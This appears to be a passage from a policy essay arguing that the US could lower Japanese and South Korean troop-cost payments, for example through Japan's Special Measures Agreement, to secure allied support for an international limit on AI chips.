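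President Lee would need to show voters a clear benefit that did not go to a chip company. A lower payment for American troops would qualify, because most South Koreans have opposed paying more. It would also make the safety argument more credible, because Washington would be giving up money as well as asking for restraint.

Waiving both countries' payments entirely would cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of its defence budget. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI development carries even a modest risk of catastrophe would consider that cheap, provided the limit worked. Scher and colleagues already suggest offering hesitant countries benefits such as security to encourage them to join. They also mention sanctions if stronger incentives are needed, but allies would presumably prefer a discount on troop costs.

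Ending the argument over troop costs would also have some value. Ogi warns that officials who spend their energy on burden-sharing talks have less time to plan Japan's defence with their American colleagues. But the same small groups of officials in Tokyo and Seoul would probably have to help negotiate a chip limit.

The best form of relief for Japan would be a clause in the Special Measures Agreement (SMA) now under negotiation that lowers its payment from about 300 billion yen a year to 211 billion while a chip limit is in force. Japan would have its SMA by April even if no one ever negotiated the limit. The US could still offer the reduction of 89 billion yen a year later, and Japan would not have to make concessions to get the larger US demand withdrawn. Equipment makers would still need separate compensation, perhaps from a fund supported by all the countries in the chip agreement.
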